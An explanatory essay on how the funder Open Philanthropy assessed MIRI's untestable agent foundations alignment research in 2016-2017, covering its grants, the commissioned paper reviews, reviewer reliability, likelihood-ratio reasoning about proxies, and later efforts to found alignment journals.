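# How funders judged progress in alignment theory before it could be tested

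## What funders had to judge, and why they needed proxies

Alignment theory is mathematical and conceptual work on how to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue the aims their makers intend. In the 2010s, much of it could not be tested because no suitable system existed yet. Funders still had to decide whom to support and how much to give, so they relied on indirect signs of quality, such as expert opinion or the interest of other scientists. The best documented case is the grantmaker Open Philanthropy's assessment, in 2016 and 2017, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley.

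### The researchers and the funder

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. As Open Philanthropy understood it, the institute spent several years mainly writing and speaking about AI safety problems and co-hosting a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and turned to technical research, which MIRI (2025) describes as its main focus until about 2022. Since then it has put most of its effort into public warnings and policy work, and supports only a small amount of alignment research.

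Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It made the grants to MIRI before changing its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

Open Philanthropy's four grants for MIRI's general support, and some of the other gifts that MIRI has received since 2016, with the dates and amounts in Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, MIRI (2020) and MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), were these:

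| Date | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $500,000 |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $3,750,000 over three years |
| February 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $2,652,500 over two years, including an addition in November 2019 |
| April 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $7,703,750 over two years |
| April 2020 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $300,000 |
| April 2020 | Long-Term Future Fund | $100,000 |
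| December 2025 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1,600,000 in matching funds |
| Early 2026 | Anonymous donor | $2,900,000 |
| Early 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $10,000,000 |

Open Philanthropy's four grants add up to about $14.6 million. The other rows are only a selection. For example, they include nothing from 2021, although MIRI says that generous support in 2020 and 2021 is why it needed no fundraiser until late 2025. By 2025 MIRI mostly did work other than theory, so the money it received in 2025 and 2026 is weak evidence of what anyone thought of the theory.

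### Four research topics

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the programme that Open Philanthropy later had to judge. Agent foundations is mathematical research into how an ideal agent should reason and decide. Two of the agenda's six topics concern tolerance of human error and the specification of values, and the other four make up what MIRI calls highly reliable agent design. Daniel Dewey, who then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, characterised that part in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017) as an attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making in a complete, principled and theoretically satisfying way.

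Dewey uses "epistemology" for the question of how a system should learn about a world that contains it. Ray Solomonoff's classic idealisation, published in 1964, puts the learner outside the world. The learner receives one bit at a time and predicts the next by weighing all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. A real machine is part of the world it studies, and nobody had a satisfactory formal statement of the learning problem for that case.

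Decision theory studies which available action is best. The difficulty is saying what "would happen" if a deterministic program did something that it will not in fact do. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Now suppose the players are exact copies of one program and neither can affect the other. An agent using standard causal reasoning holds its opponent's move fixed while varying its own, so it defects. But the copies always make the same move, so they can only both cooperate or both defect, and they do better if they cooperate. This answer is easy to accept for exact copies, but it is hard to generalise to an opponent that runs the same algorithm in a different programming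 language, or that makes the same move only 98% of the time.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements whose truth is determined by logic but would take too much work to figure out. Someone may know the complete design of a Rube Goldberg machine and still not know which of two chutes a ball will come out of, because tracing the mechanism would take too long. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes a reasoner who knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

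The remaining topic, reasoning about more powerful agents, is called Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. A system that builds a smarter successor cannot work out in advance everything the successor will do, or the successor would not be smarter. It needs some abstract reason to trust the successor. The obvious reason is that the successor reasons by the same sound rules as its maker, but the maker cannot use those rules to prove that they are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system of sufficient power cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove the consistency of a successor that uses the same system either.

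### MIRI's case for the work

It is not obvious why puzzles of this kind should bear on the safety of real machines. Dewey and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write detailed arguments for a connection, but they found the results unpersuasive and not very faithful to MIRI's views, so Dewey used a simpler argument instead.

The argument is that advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world, and that with many plausible systems, people will be unable to intervene once the system is capable enough. It holds that designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes, and that even minor ones are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment. The way to avoid catastrophe is therefore to understand deeply what one is building, starting with that description. The argument doesn't depend on any particular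 way a system might go wrong. Dewey read it as a case for basic science, which has uncovered many truths that would have been hard to predict (he mentions Faraday and Maxwell, Einstein, Nash and Turing).

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied under Dewey's essay that this was a decent summary, but he changed the step about minor mistakes. He meant choices that look small early in the design and later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to end text strings in the C programming language with a null character instead of storing their length, which still causes security holes decades later. He thought a serious flaw would more often make the system fail to work, or misalign it so plainly that its developers would notice, than end in disaster. He also put less weight than Dewey on problems nobody can foresee, because MIRI expected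 better understanding to help with many failures it could already predict.

Other supporters gave other reasons. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separate four arguments for this research. The most modest is that it has some incidental use for safety. On the other three, the research is indispensable, but what it would have to deliver differs. For the "deconfusion" argument, it is enough that people become less confused about agency, even if no exact theory results. The argument from precise specification requires a theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system from the ground up. The argument from prediction requires a much stronger theory, one that could predict the behaviour of any advanced system, including those built by methods nobody understands well.

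A funder's judgement of a result depends on how the goal is defined. A theorem about one idealised reasoner could be a real advance if the goal is to be less confused, but still leave nearly all the work undone if the goal is to predict how arbitrary machines will behave.

### Why nobody could run a test

Some parts of the research could be checked. Other mathematicians could go through a proof, and researchers could program small models. Soares and Fallenstein cite work by Mihály Bárász and colleagues, who implemented agents that read each other's source code and choose their moves according to what they can prove about the opponent. Some of those agents cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without being open to exploitation. Checks like these show that the mathematics is right, but not that it will help people build safe AI, which is the claim that would justify a grant.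 Researchers could not test that claim, because the theory described idealised reasoners and set efficiency aside, and the smarter-than-human systems it was meant for did not exist.

Soares and Fallenstein wrote that to have grounds for confidence in a system, one must understand exactly what problem it is to solve and why that particular system can be expected to solve it. Researchers could study the abstract problem right away, but they couldn't explain why a practical system solves it until they had the system. Soares and Fallenstein's model was Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess, which described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search that tree, but the idea of it lets programmers understand why their shortcuts work. People who doubted Shannon could write a chess program and watch it play, while alignment theory had no comparable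 test. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that work begun so early might turn out to be irrelevant, but argued that making no preparations was a larger risk.

The closest available test was to look at the AI systems of the time. Dewey searched for a case where a complete axiomatic description of an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix that system's problems, and found none. He thought the most likely explanation was that the approach is not very promising, though perhaps too few people had tried it. His failure to find a case is fair evidence against the approach if advanced AI resembles the machine learning of 2017, but weak evidence if advanced AI turns out to be very different. Much of Dewey's remaining hope for the research rested on that second possibility, and he wrote that he did not know how to get much evidence about it.

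Funders also had hardly any established experts to consult, because MIRI had deliberately picked problems that few others were studying. That choice made sense for a small institute that wanted to add something new. Rice and Manheim observe that no academic discipline had fully evaluated the results.

### Progress and relevance

Open Philanthropy asked two questions about the research: how far it had advanced on its own problems (progress), and whether solving those problems would reduce the risk from AI (relevance). Research can do well on either question and poorly on the other, and the 2016 review included judgments of both kinds. A reviewer thought one paper was technically impressive and that relatively few computer scientists could have done the work, but the funder's technical advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems was crucial. Some of the same advisers thought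 that solutions would be beneficial but that progress towards them would be difficult.

The research funded by a grant helps only if it solves its problems and the solutions matter for safety. Suppose a funder gives the problems a 20% chance of being solved and, if they are solved, a 30% chance that the solutions matter. The chance that the research helps is then 6%. A brilliant paper that triples the chance of success to 60% raises the total to 18%. Further brilliant papers can never raise it above 30%, because none of them is evidence about whether the solutions matter. It is therefore a mistake to treat technical quality, which experts can see, as a sign of importance.

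### What a proxy is worth

A proxy is an observable sign used in place of the thing a funder wants to know. Its worth depends on its likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the sign is if the research is valuable than if it is not. The rule for using it is short when one states chances as odds:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

If a funder initially thinks a research programme has a 10% chance of being valuable, the odds are 1 to 9. A sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises those odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. A sign with a ratio of 1 leaves the chance at 10%, however striking the sign is.

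Suppose 10 of 100 research programmes are valuable. If the sign appears in 60% of the valuable programmes and 20% of the rest, 6 valuable programmes and 18 others have it, so a quarter of the programmes with the sign are valuable. If it appears in 60% of both groups, 6 valuable programmes and 54 others have it, and the share is a tenth, the same as among all 100 programmes. In the first case, 76 programmes lack the sign and only 4 of them are valuable, so a funder who looks for the sign and doesn't find it should lower the estimated chance that a programme is valuable from 10% to about 5%.

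One way a proxy can mislead is by appearing whether or not the research is good. Able mathematicians prove hard theorems in unimportant fields as well as important ones, so a hard theorem can be strong evidence of progress but almost no evidence of relevance.

A proxy may also repeat another proxy. Two independent proxies with a ratio of 3 each would raise the funder's estimate from 10% to 50%. But if an admired scientist praises a paper and a colleague who has not read it passes the praise on, the colleague's praise adds no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 25%. Grants can repeat each other in the same way when one donor follows another. In 2017, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had worried that a large grant to MIRI would signal more endorsement than it intended.

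Nobody could measure these ratios in practice, because there was no long record of earlier alignment theories whose value was already known. A funder had to estimate each ratio by thinking about how the sign came about. It could start with a sign it could produce itself, by commissioning expert reviews of the papers and comparing them with predictions made beforehand. It could also check the researchers' reputation and track record at any time. A notable theorem might come later, along with an eminent researcher's endorsement. Uptake, meaning the use, extension or advocacy of the work by people outside the group, took longer to appear, as did success in recruiting new researchers.

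## Commissioning expert reviews of the papers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy tried to assess MIRI's research mainly through detailed reviews of individual papers. MIRI sent five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, and outside academics and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers reviewed them. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, especially its relevance to safer AI, and had many conversations with MIRI staff. After the reviews were finished, the advisers met for a day with Dewey, Holden Karnofsky (Open Philanthropy's executive director) and Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation.

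The four advisers were the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them read each of the four written results. The external reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Three of the written papers got two external reviews each, and the fourth, on theorem provers, got only one because it was hard to find anyone with the right background. Open Philanthropy doesn't explain why this adds up to seven reviews when there were eight reviewers. The fifth result, logical induction, was still confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

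### What each group had to judge

Beckstead gave the external reviewers and the advisers different questions. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) reprints the email in which he set them out. He asked the external reviewers whether the arguments were reasonable, how new the results were and how hard they were to get. He also asked them to judge significance, but only in the narrow sense of whether a result improved understanding of how to reason when one can't work out everything that follows from what one knows. He asked the advisers how much progress the results made on MIRI's agenda, whatever they thought of the agenda itself, and how much it would help with the risk from AI to have more results of this kind.

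Drawing on both professors and advisers was sensible. A professor who works on prediction algorithms can tell whether a theorem about them is new, but may never have thought about the dangers of advanced AI. The advisers had thought about those dangers, but some knew little about the mathematics. Both advisers who reviewed the theorem-prover paper wrote that they weren't well qualified to judge its technical merit.

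Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows how the funder worded its questions to external reviewers. To gauge difficulty, it asked how hard it would be for someone else to derive similar results, and suggested two reference points. The easy one was progress that a graduate student in the reviewer's department could match in about a month, and the hard one was progress that only a few people in the field could match in six months. Such answers are easier to compare across subjects than marks out of ten, but they combine rarity of skill with time, and a result may need a lot of one and little of the other.

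On the form, advisers assessed the argument for relevance one step at a time. They had to name the obstacle to safe AI that MIRI had in mind, say whether it was a real obstacle, and then judge how far the paper went towards removing it. They also described how the work might prove relevant or irrelevant, and rated its promise against other approaches to safe AI. A reader can therefore see at which step an adviser stopped agreeing with MIRI.

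The public reviews of the three finished papers gave these estimates and ratings:

| Paper | External reviewers on difficulty | Advisers on promise, compared with other safety work |
|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (2015) | About 20 people in the world could begin at once, and would need well under a year | One "fairly typical", one "less promising than usual" |
| "Inductive Coherence" (2016) | Neither reviewer gave an estimate | Between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual" |
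| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" (2016) | One said a couple of weeks for an expert, and a month or two to write a correct proof; the other said a day or two for a competent graduate student | Either "less promising than usual" or "no special claim to relevance" |

### What the reviewers found

The paper that did best, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerns a program that checks formal proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). Suppose a piece of software will install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is acceptable. If the new version relies on the same rules of proof, Gödel's theorem limits what the old version can prove about it. Fallenstein and Kumar weaken the assumptions with each update. A system that must survive *n* rounds of checking assumes that *n* "inaccessible cardinals" exist. These are infinite sets so large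 that ordinary set theory can't prove there are any. The system's successor assumes *n* − 1, and so on. If *n* of these sets are enough to prove a statement inside the modelled system, the outer system can accept the statement as true by assuming *n* + 1.

Logicians already knew that some layering of this kind was necessary. The external reviewer thought the paper was the first to build it, to any chosen depth, in a general-purpose theorem prover, and called it an important milestone. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on a self-updating program, and apparently had not yet built a checker for proofs inside HOL, which such a program would need. It was hard to predict whether the approach would work at scale.

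Both advisers doubted that the problem would matter. One expected future AI systems to reason mostly by rules of thumb and to use logic only when it helped, so formal self-reference would rarely cause trouble. If it did, there seemed to be easier solutions, such as adding enough axioms for a fixed number of generations. The other adviser thought there was room for legitimate disagreement. Compared with some other safety research, this adviser found the paper's assumptions moderately less plausible but the case for its relevance, given those assumptions, significantly stronger. Soares replied that MIRI did not intend to build AI out of theorem provers, and used logic because it was the best available tool for stating claims about what programs do. He said MIRI studied the paradox as a symptom of a gap in the understanding of reasoning, which adding axioms for a fixed number of generations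 would not fill.

"Inductive Coherence", by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, is about logical uncertainty. One external reviewer explained the aim using the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π. The probability that it is 7 should be about 1/10, and the probabilities for the ten possible digits should add up to 1. No program can compute a fully consistent set of probabilities for all statements of arithmetic. Garrabrant and his colleagues therefore defined a program that gives provisional estimates and improves them, and they set conditions on how the estimates for logically related statements must behave as the program improves them.

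Neither external reviewer was much impressed. One couldn't see why these were the right conditions, and pointed out that the running time is double-exponential. A program that takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps needs about 4 billion steps at *n* = 5 and about 18 billion billion at *n* = 6. Someone who had to stop early would probably be unable to tell how close the current estimate was to the final one. The other reviewer wanted to see natural examples in which the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not. The adviser whose review is public raised a similar objection about safety. The theorem is about what a system will do eventually, and a system that satisfies it could still be certain of something false when it has to act.

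Soares agreed that the paper wasn't particularly compelling on its own and that the lack of natural examples was a weakness, but he didn't accept the complaint about running time. The existing ideal models of learning can't be computed at all, so he counted a computable one as progress, even with a doubly exponential running time. They disagreed because the reviewer wanted a model of decision-makers with limited resources, while MIRI wanted a theory of ideal reasoning that was less idealized than the one it had.

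The third paper is about predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive later and later. A learner has a set of forecasters to follow and tries to do as well as the best of them. This is impossible in general if delays can grow without limit, because nearly all the answers may still be missing at any given time, leaving the learner unable to tell which forecaster to trust. Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor made the strong assumption that one forecaster in the set always makes the best possible prediction from the evidence so far. They showed that their algorithm's losses then approach that forecaster's.

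One external reviewer found several faults in the proof of the main theorem and concluded that the proof's validity could not be established, though it could probably be repaired with considerable effort. One fault concerned a bound on the chance that a random sum exceeds a threshold. The bound holds for a threshold fixed in advance, but the proof applied it to a random one. If the threshold can depend on the sum, it can be set equal to the sum, which then always reaches it. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor wrote an erratum confirming two of the points the reviewer had questioned, and MIRI updated the paper. Soares doesn't say whether the erratum also deals with the random threshold.

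The same reviewer asked why the paper ignored the simplest standard method, which weights each forecaster by its past success. Soares answered that the paper contains an example designed to make that method fail. Both exchanges were useful to a funder because other specialists could check who was right without relying on anyone's reputation.

The fourth written paper, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy, received very mixed reviews, which Open Philanthropy didn't publish. Open Philanthropy summarised the reviewers' overall view as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the theorem-prover paper as a notable exception. It also asked the advisers how productive the work was as a whole, and they thought it comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

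That is a low estimate for what MIRI considered its best work of 18 months, since the four written papers have seven authors between them. But it doesn't measure everything those people did or account for how rare their skills were. The external reviewer thought that only about 20 people could have started the theorem-prover project, though any of them could have finished the implementation within a year. The advisers stressed the word "unsupervised" because they thought a supervised student would get substantially more done in the same time. The external reviews of the online-learning paper fit this view. One reviewer complained that the paper overlooked relevant work and reinvented an existing framework with unclear notation, faults that a supervisor in the subject would probably have caught early. Soares admitted that the notation was more unusual than necessary, because the MIRI researchers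 "aren't natives to this subfield".

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It considered the second conclusion especially tentative.

### Choices that affected the verdict

A poor verdict is more informative when the researchers choose the papers, because they have good reason to send their best work. Open Philanthropy weakened this advantage by asking for a selection that favoured newer staff. It did so partly because a larger grant would have paid for new researchers, so the work of recent recruits was a better guide to what the money would buy. The other reason was that Christiano might otherwise have reviewed older work he had helped to produce.

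Soares had a more specific objection to the list. He regarded "Inductive Coherence" and the online-learning paper as a single result. One paper gave a way to respect logical relations between statements, and the other a way to learn from observed patterns. MIRI was interested in combining them because the obvious methods for doing each seemed incompatible, but a reviewer who judged either paper alone had no reason to see this. Counting the two as one would have made room for a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory, which Soares expected reviewers to find more impressive than the theorem-prover paper. The "grain of truth" paper followed earlier work that Christiano had co-written, so the conflict-of-interest rule may have kept it out.

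It was also unclear who was qualified to judge. Christiano had thought about these subjects for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem more deeply. That may be right, but people also spend longer on problems they already find promising, so his optimism could have come before his expertise. The external reviewers had the opposite problem. One wrote that MIRI's researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities", but added that this was based on a not very careful look at two or three other papers. Soares thought the remark reflected MIRI's deliberate search for problems that standard methods didn't fit. On that view, an expert in those methods could check whether a proof was correct but would be a poor judge of which problems were worth solving.

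Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, objected to using difficulty as a measure. In an email sent before the reviews, he wrote that the ideas most likely to end up in a safe AI system would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't spent years on the problem would think anyone could have found them. He thought a MIRI solution that looked hard was a sign that the researchers were still "flailing around". Some cases in the history of science support the first point, including one he mentions, the simple idea behind Judea Pearl's theory of cause and effect. But if easy results may be deep and hard ones are a sign of confusion, no difficulty rating can count against the programme, and the argument would protect the research from almost any review. A funder who accepts it needs some other test, such as whether people outside MIRI find that the simple idea solves a problem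 of theirs.

The advisers' reviews were less independent than their number suggests. One adviser answered the question about the importance of self-reference by agreeing with an essay of Christiano's. Another added a passage to a review after talking to the other reviewers, and listed better approaches that included papers by Christiano and Steinhardt, while admitting that the list was "very biased". None of this is improper in a small field, where anyone who knows the subject has worked on it or knows somebody who has. But if four advisers have read the same essays and discussed the question together, a funder can't treat their agreement as four separate pieces of evidence. The funder's staff also had ties to applicants. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) disclosed that MIRI's executive director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and that his predecessor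 now worked at GiveWell.

Anonymity probably made the external reviewers more candid, but it also keeps readers from knowing which of them had a competing theory. One reviewer volunteered that they were working on a related topic. Three of the four advisers allowed publication, so only four of the six internal reviews of the finished papers are available. Open Philanthropy also let MIRI comment on the reviews in public, and Soares replied to 24 passages, often to agree. Few funders publish so much that readers can use to check a decision. The process took several times the staff effort from MIRI that GiveWell normally asked of charities in return for a small participation grant.

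A competition is a cheaper way to use experts. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, invited proposals for safety research with money from Elon Musk. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, and a panel chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants in two rounds. The panel could compare proposals with one another, whereas the people who reviewed MIRI's papers had no comparison group. But the panel was judging plans, and weaknesses are easier to hide in a plan than in a proof. Open Philanthropy later became more worried about proposals that mentioned AI safety but continued work the researchers would have done anyway. The results also depended heavily on who was on the panel. Amodei, one of the panelists, argued for 11 first-round proposals, of which 10 advanced and four won grants. Open Philanthropy believed that those four would have been eliminated without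 him, so one reviewer may have decided about a tenth of the awards.

### How well reviewers agree and predict

Studies of ordinary research funding suggest that this is normal. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single review it was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder, so most of the variation came from something other than the application. Averaging several reviews helps, according to this formula:

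reliability of the average of *k* reviews = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the reliability of a single review. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, the four funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application. Two outsiders read most of MIRI's papers, and with two reviewers the formula gives a reliability of only 0.31 to 0.45.

Choosing better experts may not solve this. Hesselberg and colleagues expected specialists to agree more than general panel members, but found about 15% more disagreement among them, perhaps because specialists notice more things to dispute. Consistently harsh or generous reviewers accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest came from how particular reviewers reacted to particular applications. The two external reviewers of the online-learning paper also disagreed. One believed it was the only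 work on unbounded delays, while the other cited an earlier theorem that already covered them. Their estimates of its difficulty ranged from a day or two of work to a couple of weeks, and they had different kinds of people in mind. Both still thought the result added little.

Reviewers may agree more easily about weak work than about strong work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81–82% of the poorer cases but in only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of the gap arises because fundable scores covered a narrow range of the scale, so a small difference could push an application out of it. Still, the gap is a reason to be careful with the praise for the theorem-prover paper, which rests on a single external review. An adviser also called the paper the most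 impressive MIRI work they knew of, but didn't claim to be able to judge it technically.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme for Research* found high agreement among the experts, usually three per proposal, who assessed applications for a European Union research scheme. They agreed both before and after discussing the proposals, possibly because most of the proposals were strong. Differences in procedure and statistics make it hard to compare this result with those from other schemes.

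Agreement wouldn't be enough anyway, since reviewers can agree and be wrong. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites a literature review which concluded that peer review is "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". Future performance is also closer to progress than to relevance, so even a good predictor of it would have left Open Philanthropy's harder question, relevance, unanswered.

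These findings concern scores for proposals, whereas MIRI's reviewers wrote detailed arguments about finished papers. A gap in a proof is real even if only one reader in ten notices it. The funder should therefore give more weight to the specific objections than to the general impressions, which the Norwegian figures give reason to treat with caution.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a reviewer praises 40% of papers that make real progress and 15% of those that don't. Praise then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 and would raise the estimated probability that a paper makes real progress from 10% to about 23%. A lukewarm review, with no praise, has a ratio of 0.6/0.85, or about 0.7, so two independent lukewarm reviews would lower the estimate from 10% to about 5%. If outsiders find it hard to recognise progress in an unfamiliar field, as MIRI had warned before the reviews, the two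 rates of praise would be closer together and the reviews would change the estimate even less.

### Later attempts to review alignment theory

Open Philanthropy had to organise its own review partly because alignment theory had no natural journal. In 2025 and 2026 some researchers tried to create one, starting with papers from ILIAD, a 2024 alignment theory conference in Berkeley with about 120 participants. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, reported that the first issue took more than eight months and contained nine papers of good overall quality. The organisers had randomly assigned each submitting author two papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers also found it harder than expected to apply a consistent standard. A funder would have trouble relying on a verdict produced this way, even from reviewers sympathetic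 to the subject.

For the next conference, in August 2025, the organisers offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. They also offered one reviewer of each accepted paper $100 to write a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. These experiments led to the planned Alignment journal, whose founders report very little conflict with authors over the abstracts. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond after the conference. The founders want the journal to help outsiders, including funders, recognise good alignment research. They expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and to look for reviewers across the whole research community.

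A reviewer abstract would preserve much of what made the 2016 reviews useful, since a list of caveats is more useful to a funder than just knowing that a paper was published. It would be less informative about relevance. *An Alignment Journal*, the project's first announcement, says the founders will assess papers on theoretical soundness and on whether they deepen understanding. The founders don't think an academic journal can be very certain about a paper's long-term effect on the world. Funders would therefore get better evidence on the questions Beckstead gave to the external reviewers, but would still need someone to answer the ones he gave to the advisers.

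A more conventional outlet is the main conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which included a special track on alignment in early 2025 (AAAI, 2025) and did so again (AAAI, 2026). The journal's founders doubt that large conferences suit theory, because the reviewers are rushed and tend to favour short-term gains in AI capabilities.

### The advisers' view of relevance ten years later

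In 2016, the advisers agreed most strongly that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI by 2036. Transformative AI means AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution.

Half of that time has passed, and the part of the condition about deep learning has held up well. The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, who want more theory, acknowledge that capable models now guide theoretical work and allow extremely useful tests. Nobody yet knows whether such systems will become transformative by 2036, but the scenario in which the advisers expected least from MIRI's agenda looks more likely than when they described it.

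One adviser made a more specific prediction in the anonymised reviews, that people would probably be unable to rely on highly principled reasoning in AI and would have to train systems to reason well, then find out by experience how reliable they were. That is a fair description of how developers work in 2026. It is not strong evidence against MIRI, because Soares wrote at the time that he saw no disagreement about what would happen by default. He disagreed with the advisers on two other points. He thought it would be much harder than they believed to make smarter-than-human systems safe without a principled understanding of their reasoning, and that basic research had a better chance than they believed of changing which kind of advanced AI came first.

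The second of these beliefs now looks wrong, since ten years of agent foundations research did not move the field away from deep learning. The first is still unresolved. If Soares was right about it, the success of deep learning has made the lack of a theory more dangerous, but it has also made the theory MIRI was working on less likely to apply to the systems people build.

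## Comparing the reviews with predictions made beforehand

Before Open Philanthropy sent out the papers, Beckstead asked Soares and Yudkowsky to predict what the reviewers would say. Soares (2016) reprints the request and his answer in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. Beckstead also asked which results the funder should treat as informative, and invited MIRI to say if the exercise looked like a waste of time. He thought having the answers first would make the reviews easier to interpret.

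### What a prediction adds

Researchers who get a bad review can nearly always find a reason why the reviewer missed the point. If they gave the reason beforehand, at least they didn't make it up to explain the review away. But predicting bad reviews can also prevent them from later citing a good review as support. Suppose they say that reviewers will be lukewarm 80% of the time whether the work is valuable or worthless. A lukewarm review then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the researchers have claimed that reviews carry no information.

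Suppose instead that researchers put the chance of a lukewarm review at 80% if the work is valuable and 95% if it is worthless. A lukewarm review then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.84 and barely changes the funder's estimate of the work's value, but a favourable one (20% against 5%) has a ratio of 4. Researchers can therefore reasonably expect to do badly and still think the reviews are worth commissioning. A funder can tell which claim the researchers are making only if they give both percentages.

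### Soares's forecasts

Beckstead suggested four grades: "good", "bad", "meh" and "I don't know what this is". Soares used the first three and warned that he hadn't thought very hard about the numbers.

A Brier score measures how far such a forecast was from what happened. For each grade, one takes the forecast probability, subtracts 1 if the grade occurred and 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. The score is the sum of the three squares. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who was certain of the wrong grade scores 2. Someone who knows nothing and gives each grade one chance in three scores 0.67. Soares gave "Inductive Coherence" a 20% chance of "bad", 60% of "meh" and 20% of "good". If the verdict was "meh", his score is

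0.2² + (0.6 − 1)² + 0.2² = 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.24

His forecasts for the external reviews, with the scores they earn, were these:

| Paper | Bad / meh / good | Published external reviews | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Two, lukewarm | 0.24 if "meh" |
| Online learning with delays | 35% / 57% / 8% | Two, negative | 0.75 if "bad", 0.31 if "meh" |
| Optimal predictors (Kosoy's draft) | 40% / 35% / 25% | None | No score possible |
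| Theorem prover | 25% / 65% / 10% | One, favourable | 1.30 if "good" |

No reviewer used these grades, so scoring the predictions requires sorting the reviews into them. The sorting in the table is a judgement that neither Open Philanthropy nor Soares made, and it matters most for the online-learning paper. "Bad" seems the better description, since one reviewer could not accept the proof and the other thought the paper added very little. But "meh" is defensible, because the first reviewer also wrote that the results were new and that the proof could probably be repaired. Soares's average score on the three papers is 0.76 if this one is graded "bad", which is worse than the even guess, and 0.62 if it is graded "meh", which is slightly better.

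His percentages may describe individual reviewers rather than an overall verdict, because he wrote of what "most reviewers" and "a small subset" would think. If each of the five published reviews counts separately, his average is 0.48 on a generous reading and 0.82 on a harsh one, which also grades the first review of "Inductive Coherence" as "bad".

Three papers are far too few to show how good Soares's predictions were. Even if his percentages had been exactly right, he would have averaged about 0.54 over many repetitions, because he spread them widely across the possible outcomes. It would take a few dozen papers to distinguish that from 0.67 with any confidence. MIRI (2016) published Soares's own assessment that the reviews mostly matched his predictions and that he had held them with low confidence. His assessment is fair for the two papers on logical uncertainty, but the theorem-prover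 paper did much better than he expected.

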